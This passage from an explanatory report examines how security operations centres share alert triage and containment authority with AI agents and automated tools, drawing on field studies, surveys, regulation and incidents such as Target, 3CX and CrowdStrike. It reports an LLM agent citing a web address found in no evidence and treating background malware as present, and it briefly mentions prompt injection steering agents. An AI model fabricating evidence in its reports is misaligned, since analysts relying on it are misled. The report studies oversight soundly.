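| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 of them less serious. They never overruled the agent when it judged an alert benign.

Some of the changes came from the analysts' local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer reachable from the internet without giving it a public address. Both intruders and students use these tunnels. The analysts knew how common they were on campus, but the agent had no tool for finding this out. The analysts were probably right in most of these cases, although the same assumption could lead them to dismiss a tunnel set up by an intruder on the same network.

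Banstola and colleagues found one clear error by the agent among the seven cases that it judged malicious and the analyst judged benign. The alert mentioned a piece of malware as background, and the agent reported it as if it were on the computer. The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

Analysts were also sceptical about the agent's proposed actions. The researchers report that analysts kept its recommendation on 74 of the 108 tickets, or 69%, but that figure includes 38 benign verdicts, for which the agent recommended no action. Analysts removed the proposed action from 34 of the other 70 drafts, nearly half. In two of these cases, somebody had already taken the action. The proposals ranged from further investigation to isolating a computer, so the 34 removals can't all be counted as avoided outages.

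*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a case from an earlier test of the agent. An alert flagged a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The agent judged it malicious and recommended isolating the host and blocking the outside address. When the analyst told it to check the traffic, the agent found a request for an image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)". The detection rule had apparently mistaken this for the database function REVERSE, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. Under supervision with veto, the agent might have isolated the host before anyone read the request.

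### Familiar evidence and editable instructions

In the agent's first four weeks, analysts tried it on only three tickets. It reported the results of its lookups as text, which the analysts were unwilling to accept even though it was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand.

In late May the researchers added automatic screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted. Use rose soon afterwards, and in the last four weeks analysts ran about 48% of the SOC's tickets through the agent. Of the 105 reports they filed after the change, 95 contained at least some of the agent's screenshots.

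Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on verifiability, meaning that an analyst can confirm a claim without redoing the work. A separate program captures the screenshot of a reputation service's page, so the language model can't invent it the way it can invent a sentence about what the service reported. This explanation is plausible, but convenience may explain as much of the rise in adoption as trust does. Analysts had always attached such screenshots to their own reports, so a draft without them left much of the job undone.

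A screenshot is also limited as evidence, because it can confirm what a search returned but not that the agent searched in the right place. Agents in ALERT-BENCH often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless, and a screenshot of such a search would be accurate even if that conclusion was wrong. An attentive analyst can still use the screenshot to check the agent's work. One analyst at the university pointed out that a screenshot showed no results because the agent had searched only one kind of log.

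On another ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take the episode as a sign that analysts remained vigilant, but one case is weak evidence for that. On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent the agent no message after their opening request.

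Analysts could also rewrite the agent's standing instructions, including the order of its searches, when to abandon a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. The researchers scored how similar each final report was to the agent's draft. A report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and computers as the draft.

| Instructions in use | Tickets | Median similarity |
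|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

Banstola and colleagues link the ability to shape the agent with greater comfort in trusting it. The middle row suggests that the report's layout may explain the reuse instead. Similarity was 24 percentage points higher with the revised default, which changed only the layout and not the agent's searches or procedure. Nobody assigned the instructions at random, so the tickets or analysts may also have differed. But if layout has anything like this much influence, a high reuse score is weak evidence that analysts found the agent accurate.

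Personal instructions may make the agent a weaker check on its user. An analyst who always stops investigating once traffic resembles a routine software update can tell the agent to stop there too. Its drafts will then match her conclusions more often, and it will catch fewer of her mistakes. In one conversation, an analyst told the agent that nothing under the university's domain was malicious. If the agent kept that as a standing rule, it could miss an intruder who had taken over a university server.

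### Reuse and calibrated trust

A high reuse rate doesn't show that the analysts' trust was calibrated. To test that, researchers would need to know which of the agent's 108 verdicts were right, but nobody judged them independently. The analysts had read the agent's reasoning before they decided, so when the verdicts matched, both may have judged the case soundly or the analyst may have copied the agent. In Bono's phishing trial, people who were wrongly told that an email was safe missed the attack far more often than people who judged the email unaided.

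Copying the agent's verdicts would do the most harm among the 38 tickets that the agent labelled benign. Suppose one in 100 of its benign verdicts concealed an attack. A batch of 38 would then have about a 68% chance (0.99^38) of containing no such error. Complete agreement would therefore be likely whether analysts checked the drafts carefully or approved them without reading them.

The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent. Choosing the kinds it handled well would be a sophisticated form of calibrated trust. But the researchers have no results for the tickets the analysts withheld, so they can't tell whether the analysts selected well or followed habit.

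The final reports also omit some of the disagreement. On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. They may have had good reasons, but a reviewer who reads only the final report won't know that the agent was uncertain. A SOC that relies on later audits should keep the agent's original draft with the ticket.

Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. If these analysts worked without seeing the agent's drafts, comparing their results with the originals would at least show whether the first analysts agreed with the drafts or were influenced by them. The researchers also acknowledge that the agent was not officially approved and analysts used it at their own risk, which probably made them more cautious. Official approval could weaken that caution. Near the end of the study, one of the heaviest users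 said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent).

### Estimates of time saved

For the three heaviest users, Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved 30% to 50% of the time spent on a ticket. They measured the time with the agent but had to ask the analysts how long the work took by hand:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median with the agent | Own estimate by hand |
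|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

A3's figures are consistent with a time saving of about half, and A2's with anything from almost nothing to half. A5 reported saving ten minutes per ticket, which implies that a ticket took about 31 minutes by hand, slightly more than A5's estimate for a complex case. The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the time spent working with the agent, and the true saving could be larger than the table suggests. It could also be smaller, because people often misjudge how long a task used to take.

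In the earlier test, the researchers who had built the agent timed themselves processing eight tickets both by hand and with the agent, alternating which came first. They report an average saving of about 40%, although the total of their published times fell by 36%. The saving depended heavily on the order, because the second attempt at each ticket benefited from what they had learned in the first. The agent cut the time by 56% on the four tickets they did by hand first, but by only 4% on the four they did with the agent first.

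On first attempts alone, tickets took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the agent, a saving of 37%. This comparison is fairer but very small, with four different tickets on each side. A saving of about a third on routine tickets seems plausible, but all the evidence for it comes from people who built the agent or chose to use it.

### Tools built with a company's analysts

*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, presented by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues at a workshop in February 2026, describes a similar project. Two graduate students worked remotely as analysts in a company's SOC for six months and developed tools with the staff. One tool drafted explanations of how an incident had happened, another looked for computers whose security software had stopped reporting, and a third wrote searches for the SIEM.

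The evidence consists of the students' observations and what analysts told them, and includes no measurements of accuracy or time. A month after the students left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. Two of the researchers had also worked on the university study, so the projects do not provide fully independent support for building tools this way.

Their account does explain one way AI can affect containment without the authority to carry it out. Analysts often had to ask employees whether suspicious activity was really theirs. If the reply was slow, the SOC could have to lock an innocent person's account. With AI helping to write searches, analysts could get more of the evidence from logs and depend less on a reply. Better searches change p, the probability in the containment threshold that the attack is real, before anyone has to choose between locking the account and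 waiting.

The search tool first needed knowledge that was mainly in the analysts' heads. They were willing to talk about how they investigated, but kept putting off writing it down until the SOC's director required it. The university agent lacked this kind of knowledge when it hesitated over students' Cloudflare tunnels. Somebody has to record such facts and keep them up to date, which takes up some of the time an agent saves.

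### Microsoft's records of live operations

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. Security Copilot is an AI assistant that summarises incidents, suggests responses and helps analysts write searches. The data cover 95,522 incidents over six months of 2024.

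Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. In simplified form:

reduction = 1 − (adopters' time after ÷ before) / (non-adopters' time after ÷ before)

Suppose adopters' average time to resolve an incident falls from 60 minutes to 45, a ratio of 0.75, while non-adopters' average time rises from 50 minutes to 53.5, a ratio of 1.07. The estimated reduction is 1 − 0.75/1.07, or about 30%. The comparison removes any change that affected both groups equally, such as an increase in harder incidents.

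| Time since adoption | Estimated reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First month | −3% (slower) | 0.82 |
| Second month | 13% | 0.40 |
| Third month onwards | 30% | 0.049 |

The 30% is Microsoft's headline result. Organisations may need time to learn the tool, as Bono and colleagues suggest, which would explain the delay. But the 30% is the only one of the three estimates that is statistically significant. It is barely so, and would not be after a standard correction for testing three periods. When the researchers removed the minimum incident length, the estimate fell to 23% and was no longer significant, although most of their other variations gave results close to 30%.

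They also acknowledge that they can't establish cause. An organisation might buy Copilot because its SOC has received a bigger budget, which could also pay for more analysts. The organisations that expect the greatest benefit are the most likely to buy it, and the study included only adopters that had used it at least 200 times.

For understanding how authority is divided between people and AI, the study's use of resolution time as its outcome is a bigger problem than its statistics. Incidents close sooner when analysts find the evidence faster, but also when they accept a summary without checking it. The study doesn't count missed attacks, so its results can't distinguish the two. It also leaves out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which may well include some of the most serious. Bono's paper on the phishing trial cites another Microsoft study of live operations, which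 covers endpoint management, the upkeep of an organisation's computers.

Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response is closer to sharing the decision itself. Banstola and colleagues describe it as a cloud system that classifies alerts and suggests remedies, using models trained on data from Microsoft's Defender security products. Hahn and colleagues report that it has performed well on aggregate measures but that its effect on individual analysts' work remains unexamined. Aggregate accuracy doesn't measure whether analysts accept the right suggestions and reject the wrong ones.

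### Ranking the queue

Software can also influence analysts by deciding what they see first. Freitas and colleagues describe the ranking system behind Microsoft's Defender Queue Assistant, which tens of thousands of organisations use. It treats each incident as a collection of features, such as the detection rule that fired, the attack technique and whether an important machine is involved. Rare features count for more. If N is the number of past incidents and n the number that contain a feature, its rarity is

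log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Among a million incidents, a feature that occurs in 100 has a rarity of 9.2, and one that occurs in half has a rarity of 0.7. Since a rare feature can be trivial, Microsoft's security researchers can multiply its rarity by anything from 0.1 to 2. The system then adjusts for how often the feature appears in the incident, with each repetition adding less, and adds up the results.

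Analysts see the features that contributed most to the score. These are terms in the sum that produces the score, so the explanation can't differ from the calculation the way a language model's written justification might.

Security experts reviewed the queues of 1,000 organisations without seeing the system's ranking. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten incidents were also in the experts' top ten. The figure was 52.1% for ordering by severity and 13.7% for ordering by time. Some of the agreement may reflect shared opinions, because adding the security researchers' multipliers to the basic formula raised its score from 78.6% to 90.3%.

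Users kept the system's ranking of incidents 97.4% of the time across 354,403 working sessions. This is weak evidence of trust, since people often leave defaults alone, and an analyst can keep the order on her screen but open the fifth incident first. Freitas and colleagues interpret the figure as a sign of adoption and do not claim that it proves the ranking's value.

In a SOC that never reaches the end of its queue, a low rank can amount to dismissal, even though every incident stays in the queue and the analyst seems to keep all authority. Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier finding that large organisations may see up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. There, the ranking largely determines which 118 incidents go unresolved. The experts identified only the 20 most urgent incidents in each queue, so the evaluation can't measure how many real attacks were ranked near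 the bottom.

### Override and reversal rates

These studies report very different rates of analysts overruling software. Users changed Microsoft's queue order in 2.6% of sessions. At the university, analysts changed a third of the agent's verdicts and removed nearly half of its proposed actions. The figures measure different decisions, and all come from people who built or sell the tool being studied.

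Even a reliable override rate would be hard to interpret alone. Suppose two agents each give 1,000 verdicts, and analysts correctly overrule 100 from each, an override rate of 10%. If the first agent made 100 mistakes and the second made 300, the analysts caught all of the first agent's mistakes but missed 200 of the second's. Reviewing a random sample of alerts without seeing the agents' verdicts would help to tell the two agents apart.

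None of these field studies followed a system that isolated computers or disabled accounts by itself, so they do not show how often people reverse automatic containment. The closest figure comes from the supercomputing centre, where roughly two in five automatically blocked alerts had a legitimate explanation, whether or not anyone lifted the block.

A SOC that keeps its own count of the software's mistakes would have to record why it reversed each action. Staff eventually reconnect most isolated laptops, including infected ones that have since been cleaned, so counting every reconnection as a mistake would greatly overstate the total. A count of confirmed mistakes would be too low, because nobody asks the SOC to lift a wrongful block they haven't noticed.

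## What practitioners and regulators say about approval and responsibility

Logs of overrides and reversals record what analysts did, but not who decided that the software could act or who took the blame when it was wrong. Researchers mostly learn these things by asking people. The answers are good evidence of policies and worries, but much poorer evidence of how people behave when handling an alert.

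### How security managers would set the level

Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts for *Navigating Autonomy* (2024) between November 2023 and January 2024. Twenty-five were managers, including 16 chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for an organisation's security. Nearly all worked in Switzerland. The experts chose one of five levels of automation for each of their own tasks.

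The researchers found that the experts first considered the task and their trust in the AI. They asked whether the task suited a machine's abilities and how urgent it was. Their trust depended on whether they could oversee the AI, what experience they had with it and whether they could understand its results. They then weighed the benefit of using the AI instead of a person against the risk, which included how often the AI erred, how far the damage could spread and whether anyone could undo it.

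An expert who had seen the software correctly classify a hundred logins like the one at 02:10 might let it disable the clerk's account, because only one person would lose access and the help desk could restore it. If the account belonged to the finance director and it was the night before the annual results, the same expert might insist on approval, even though only the impact would be different.

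The containment threshold uses much the same considerations as the experts' framework. Urgency raises D, the damage done while the software waits. Wide or irreversible effects raise F, the harm done by a wrongful containment. But the framework has no weights, so two managers could agree on every factor and still choose different levels. It also describes how managers reason without showing whether they reason well.

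The experts' examples show where this reasoning leads:

| Level | When experts would choose it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, decision support | The task needs context, creativity or personal responsibility | Risk assessment, policy drafts |
| 2, human approval | Not urgent, but possibly far-reaching | Patching, isolating infected machines |
| 3, human veto | Far-reaching and hard to reverse | Storage management |
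| 4, act and inform | Urgent and reversible | Firewall settings, phishing detection |
| 5, fully automated | Routine, with little impact | Malware detection, distributing user privileges |

Some of these choices are hard to defend. The experts treated isolating infected machines as work that can wait, although one pointed out that ransomware sometimes breaks out within an hour of the first infection. A veto over an irreversible action helps only if the analyst uses it before the software acts, and Roch and colleagues report that experts had difficulty understanding or applying the veto level. It also seems strange to fully automate the distribution of user privileges, since a mistake could give an intruder an administrator's rights. Slankamenac, the AI specialist at Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent should have less authority when its actions change who has access to what.

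Detection is in the bottom two rows. A detector that judges a file or an email harmless has in effect dismissed it. The experts wanted to approve isolations but were willing to hand over these dismissals. At level 5, they did not want to be notified of each decision, because the messages would overwhelm them.

Seven of the 27 participants said they didn't trust AI. Others described building trust as they would with a new employee, starting with minor tasks under close supervision. One described his attitude as "never trust, and verify". Roch and colleagues warn that if experts insist on the final say on every decision, the AI can't relieve them of repetitive work or react in time.

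The experts regarded AI as hypothetical for most of their daily tasks, so they were largely predicting how they would use it. Only one had an operational role. Analysts who handle alerts all day might give different answers, particularly about how much checking they have time for.

### Who answers for a mistake

In May 2026, ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 of them who use AI at work. ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) gives their answers on who is held accountable when an action recommended by AI leads to an incorrect outcome:

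| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The human decision-maker | 50% |
| It varies with the severity of the issue | 21% |
| It is ambiguous | 10% |
| Nobody clearly owns the outcome | 8% |
| No such outcome encountered yet | Just over 10% |

About 18% of respondents work where responsibility is unclear. The 50% figure for "human decision-maker" is harder to interpret, because the term could mean the analyst who clicked "approve", the manager who allowed the software to make recommendations, or the executive who bought it. ISC2 doesn't print the full question, so readers can't tell which one respondents had in mind.

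ISC2 also infers that 89% of respondents have seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes, because only about 11% said they had not. But respondents who knew their company's policy could have said who would be held accountable without ever having seen a mistake, so the 89% is better read as an upper limit.

Almost a quarter of respondents (24%) said their organisation often or very often expects them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI produced it, and another 40% said this happens sometimes. ISC2 doesn't report how many of the 24% also said that the human decision-maker takes the blame. That figure would show roughly how many people answer for decisions they can't properly judge.

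### How much authority SOCs say they grant

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations. Its publisher, the SANS Institute, sells training to security staff but not detection software. Of all respondents, 79% use AI or machine learning, but only 36% work in security operations centres that have made these tools part of a defined workflow. The other 43% use them outside one.

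Crowley argues that this gap is an organisational problem, in which analysts use AI individually and nobody systematically checks the results. His survey can't show how serious the problem is, because it doesn't distinguish analysts who ask a chatbot to tidy a report from those who ask it whether to close an alert. Relying on a chatbot for such decisions would be a form of weak delegation, which a written policy doesn't record.

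Darktrace's *Chapter 3* reports survey responses from security professionals on how much authority AI has. In 70% of cases, AI could act only with human approval. In 14% it could take some actions independently, and in 13% it could only recommend actions. Darktrace sells software that responds to attacks automatically, so the many SOCs that don't yet allow this are potential customers.

The figures probably understate how much software does alone. Each respondent chose one level for a whole SOC, but the same SOC may let software block known malicious addresses and require approval before isolating a server. The levels also describe actions, so respondents may not have counted alerts that software dismisses automatically.

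Among Darktrace's respondents, 89% said they had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI output, but 74% said they were limiting the AI's autonomy until it became easier to explain. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63% must have said both. Perhaps the tools display reasons that people can read but don't yet trust enough to act on, or perhaps respondents were reluctant to admit that they don't understand their own tools.

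### What people can report about their own reliance

Surveys and interviews can uncover work that system logs miss. In the ISC2 survey, 65% said they now spend more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% said they spend more time checking AI output. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* similarly reports, from 32 interviews, that AI reduced the number of alerts but professionals then had to interpret explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails.

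In interviews, people can also explain why they don't use a tool, whereas a log would record only that it went unused. Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed 15 analysts, data scientists and managers at a large international financial organisation. Staff there often didn't use the AI tools available to them, for reasons that included mistrust, fear for their jobs and poor channels for feedback.

Self-reports are much weaker evidence of whether someone relies too much on a system. An analyst who wrongly accepts a "harmless" verdict doesn't know she has made a mistake, so she can't report it. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial who deferred to a wrong clearance might honestly have said afterwards that they checked every email, because they had opened each one and made a decision.

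Of ISC2's respondents, 62% were highly concerned about over-reliance on more autonomous AI, and 63% spend more time checking. These figures don't measure how common over-reliance is or whether the checks work. Someone can spend longer reading a persuasive explanation and become more confident in a wrong answer.

The answers also depend on who is asked. In a separate SANS survey of 69 security leaders, 59% said that management pays close attention to the SOC's needs in hiring and keeping staff. Only 32% of the practitioners agreed. Crowley treats this as two views of the same organisations, but the leaders and practitioners may work in different ones. The gap is still a reason for caution about interviews conducted almost entirely with managers, such as those by Roch and colleagues, because a CISO can describe the approval policy accurately and know little about how analysts carry it out.

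### Should a person approve every consequential action?

Practitioners disagree about how much authority to give software over containment. Some want a person to approve any action that could do serious harm. Others think this would create so many requests that approval would become a formality, and that people should set the software's limits in advance.

Accountability is the most common argument for approval. Marques, a speaker at a panel discussion reported by ISC2 (2026), said that AI should not make critical decisions independently because nobody can hold a machine accountable. ISC2 has an interest in this view, since it trains and certifies the people who would approve the decisions.

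A better argument, in my reading of the evidence the experts gave, concerns context.

 

A person who reviews a case as it arises may get it right even if the people who wrote the limits didn't foresee it. The experts Roch and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI could apply general knowledge to a particular company and its risks. A rule that lets software isolate any server showing signs of ransomware may be sensible on most days but disastrous on the day the company runs its payroll. An approver also offers some protection against manipulation. Slankamenac warns that attackers can push an agent towards an action by hiding instructions in the emails, logs and web pages it reads. An approver who looks at the original email might notice the trick, but one who reads only the agent's summary probably won't.

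Aaron Bugal, a field CISO at the security company Sophos, takes a moderate version of this position in an interview with PCQuest. He wants a person to be able to review, interrupt or redirect any automated response that could affect essential systems or disrupt users. He accepts that some decisions need approval beforehand while others need only supervision. Sophos sells a managed service that combines AI with human analysts, and his position suits that product.

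The objections to requiring human approval for every action are delay and volume. Slankamenac points out that a company can automate a whole investigation and still leave the response waiting for one person. If agents propose 300 actions a day to a team of eight analysts with 56 working hours between them, checking each action properly for ten minutes would take 50 of those hours. One-minute checks would take five hours and leave time for other work, but they would be unlikely to catch a mistaken proposal that the agent has explained well.

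Slankamenac would rather have people set policies and thresholds and make the few most important decisions. Business leaders would decide which processes the company must keep running, and security staff would build those limits into the agent's permissions. He doesn't think an instruction in the agent's prompt is enough. If an agent must never delete infrastructure, its account should not have permission to delete anything. Dariel stands to gain from this view, because companies that automate more need firms like it to build the systems.

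Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, also calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and remedy threats at machine speed. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises the same doubt about human approval of AI agents in general, which companies will soon deploy by the thousands.

Setting limits in advance also requires deciding how many mistakes are acceptable. Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept one or two wrongful actions in a hundred. That is much stricter than in the earlier laptop example, where isolation was worthwhile even if 39 out of 40 suspicions were wrong. A company that insisted on Slankamenac's error rate would have to leave many likely intrusions waiting for an analyst.

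Slankamenac and Bugal disagree less than their slogans suggest. Slankamenac wants explicit approval for some actions and would put others off limits, while Bugal lets software do a good deal unsupervised. They differ mainly over how many actions count as consequential, and neither includes dismissing a case among them. PCQuest reports that software alone closes more than half of the cases in Sophos's managed service, which has over 60,000 customers. Several systems assess each case, and uncertain ones can go to a senior analyst, but the article gives no figure for attacks closed by mistake.

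Bugal recommends reviewing the software's decisions closely for the first 90 to 180 days. This would help find faults present from the start, but it would not catch attackers who change their methods after that period or faults introduced by later updates.

He also describes a compromise for containment, in which software restricts a suspicious process or stops a user from opening new sessions while analysts finish the investigation. Let f be the cost of a wrongful restriction and s the share of the damage that it prevents. With a perfect reviewer, restricting beats waiting when

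p > f / (f + sD)

The threshold for fully isolating the server in the earlier example was 0.91. A restriction that costs $5,000 and prevents half of the $20,000 of damage has a threshold of 5,000 / 15,000 = 0.33. The software could then apply the restriction on much weaker evidence and leave the decision about isolation to a person.

### Blame without control

Marques's argument assumes that a person who approves an action controls it. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines cases where this was untrue. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight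 447.

Suppose an agent recommends closing an alert, its report omits the decisive log, and an analyst has 90 seconds to approve the recommendation. If the alert was for a real attack, the record will show her name beside the decision. The company can say that a person approved it, and the vendor can say that its product only made a recommendation. Yet the people who chose the agent's searches and set the analyst's workload had more influence over the result than she did.

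Fear of blame can also distort approvals, much as it pressured analysts at managed providers to report every suspicious alarm. An analyst who expects to be blamed for outages may refuse to approve justified isolations.

Setting limits in advance moves responsibility towards the managers who write them, which is fairer because they have more control. But it can leave no one responsible for an individual mistake, especially if the manager who set the limit has left or the agent stayed within it and still did harm. The named owner and expiry date in a permission matrix make this less likely. A SOC that relies on approval should check that approvers have time to investigate, access to the original evidence and the freedom to refuse.

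### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

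Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not generally require a person to approve every action, so supervision with a veto can be enough. For remote biometric identification, however, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

Most SOC tools probably fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. An agent that only triages alerts at a power company would therefore not be high-risk on that ground.

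The recital doesn't exempt security tools from the rest of the list. The Act also treats some systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour as high-risk. These might include software that scores staff as possible insider threats, depending on its purpose and how the employer uses the scores. A vendor would also have trouble claiming that a product serves cybersecurity alone if it both detects intrusions and controls physical safety equipment.

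The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### American guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its incident-response guidance, Special Publication 800-61, in April 2025. The new version organises its advice around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes an organisation should achieve, including containing incidents. The framework's examples of containment include security software that acts automatically, responders who choose the action manually, and an outside provider that acts for the organisation. NIST thus accepts both automatic and manual containment and leaves the choice to the organisation.

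In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the same framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Like the incident-response guidance, it is voluntary for private companies.

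## Incidents in which automated defence acted or was held back

A few incidents are documented well enough to help organisations choose between automatic and manual containment. Investigators or the companies involved published what the software detected, what it had permission to do, who could stop it and how long people took to decide. Unlike simulations, these accounts describe real attackers and real outages. But each covers a single event, and most come from people or companies with an interest in how that event is portrayed.

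### Twelve days of unanswered alerts at Target

In late 2013, intruders stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, one of the largest American retailers, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. They put one kind of malicious software on the cash registers to copy card data, and another on Target's servers to send the data out. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports, outside analyses and testimony:

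| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Intruders enter the network |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Intruders install the malware that sends data out, and a second detection tool raises urgent alerts |
| 2–3 December | Intruders update that malware twice, causing more alerts, and card data starts to leave |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
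| 15 December | Target removes most of the malware |

The second tool, made by the security company FireEye, could have deleted the malware by itself. Target's security team reportedly had not allowed this, so the tool only raised alerts for a person to act on. Nobody did, and Target learned of the breach from the government twelve days later.

The intruders in this case were slow, so it is weak evidence that defence must act at machine speed. Card data began to leave about two days after the first FireEye alerts, and an analyst who investigated the alerts the next morning could have been in time. Approval before action failed here because nobody responded at all, which is a different problem from taking an hour to respond when the intruder needs 29 minutes.

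Automatic deletion would probably have helped, though perhaps not for long. The committee's staff write that it could have blocked the malware that sent the data out. By then, most of the cash registers already had the card-copying software. The intruders also had access to the network and updated their server malware twice within days, so they might have returned with a version that FireEye's tool did not recognise.

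The staff report does not explain why the team kept deletion switched off. One plausible reason is that deleting the wrong file from a server could have stopped sales in one of the busiest weeks of the year, since 30 November was the Saturday after Thanksgiving. It is also unclear why nobody followed up the alerts. They had the generic name "malware.binary", and the report suggests that the team could have taken them for false positives if the tool raised alarms often. That would be alert fatigue, but the staff had no figures on how often the tool raised alarms. The report's account of the alerts and the deletion setting relies on a single article in Bloomberg Businessweek, so these facts are less certain than the precise dates suggest.

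### A correct quarantine that looked like a false alarm

In the 3CX attack of March 2023, some customers' security software had the permission to act automatically that Target had withheld. 3CX makes telephone software for businesses and has more than 600,000 customers. Intruders planted malicious code in its desktop app, and customers received the installers as an ordinary update, with a digital signature that marked them as genuine.

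SentinelOne, which sells software that protects individual computers, reports that its product stopped the installers because of their behaviour and quarantined them by default. A customer's account partly confirms this. Thick (2023), in *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert*, wrote on behalf of an IT provider that SentinelOne's product had flagged the app and "in many cases uninstalled it" from clients' computers.

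People were slower to believe the warning. On 22 March a customer posted the SentinelOne alerts on 3CX's forum and asked whether anyone had seen the same problem with other antivirus products. According to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, 3CX's support team knew that security software was flagging the app as malware but did nothing for a week. Thick's company received official notice only on 30 March.

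The customer's question was sensible, because when only one product flags a signed update from a trusted supplier, a false alarm is usually the more likely explanation. But when an attack is new, the absence of other alerts is weak evidence that the update is safe. Suppose three other products each have a 20% chance of detecting the attack in its first week. If their chances are independent, there is a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that none of them detects it.

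Automatic quarantine protected customers who never read the alert, and those who thought it was wrong but left the quarantine in place. Supervision with veto has this advantage when the software is right and the person is busy or mistaken. However, the veto also let customers undo a correct decision. If a customer restored the app because they believed the alert was a false alarm, a log of reversals would have shown an analyst correcting the software. This is another reason not to treat every reversal as a software error.

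How much damage the quarantine prevented is unknown. SentinelOne, which has an obvious interest in the story, doesn't say how many computers it protected. Thick's phrase "in many cases" implies that the app stayed on some computers. The dates are also hard to reconcile. Thick puts the first detection on a Sunday night, apparently 26 March, which was four days after the forum post, but he may have meant the first detection among his own clients.

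### Two faulty updates

Automated defence has also caused outages. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee distributed an update that misidentified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. On many computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the antivirus software quarantined the file without human approval. The computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections.

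McAfee withdrew the update the same day and issued a correction. But computers with no network connection couldn't download it, so technicians had to restore the file by hand on each machine. McAfee later acknowledged that its tests had not covered the affected combination of Windows and antivirus versions.

CrowdStrike caused a much larger outage on 19 July 2024. At 04:09 UTC it sent new detection settings to its endpoint software on Windows. The settings told the software to check a 21st value where the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing value crashed Windows. An automatic check before release had failed to catch the fault. CrowdStrike withdrew the settings after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then.

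The two outages show what can happen when software with deep access to many computers goes wrong on all of them at once. McAfee's software followed a faulty detection rule that the company had supplied, and CrowdStrike's crashed while reading its own settings, without reaching any verdict about an attack. Neither outage resulted from an AI agent's judgement, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would isolate the wrong machine.

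In the CrowdStrike case, an average of about 109,000 computers crashed per minute, too fast for any customer to approve or veto anything. Customers also had less control than many of them probably assumed, because they could delay new versions of the program itself but not this kind of settings update. Only CrowdStrike could stop the update, and it did so fairly quickly by human standards.

Stopping the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Somebody had to start many of them in a special mode and delete a file, and those with encrypted disks often needed a recovery key as well. If each of the 8.5 million computers had taken a technician 15 minutes, the work would have taken more than two million hours. Some recovered after repeated restarts, so the real total was lower, but CrowdStrike still needed ten days to get about 99% of its Windows installations back online.

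Isolating a laptop is reversible only if the tool that reconnects it still works and can reach the laptop. McAfee's software removed a file that its own repair depended on. Before a SOC lets software act under a veto, it should test the reversal on a machine that has lost its connection as well as on one that is working normally.

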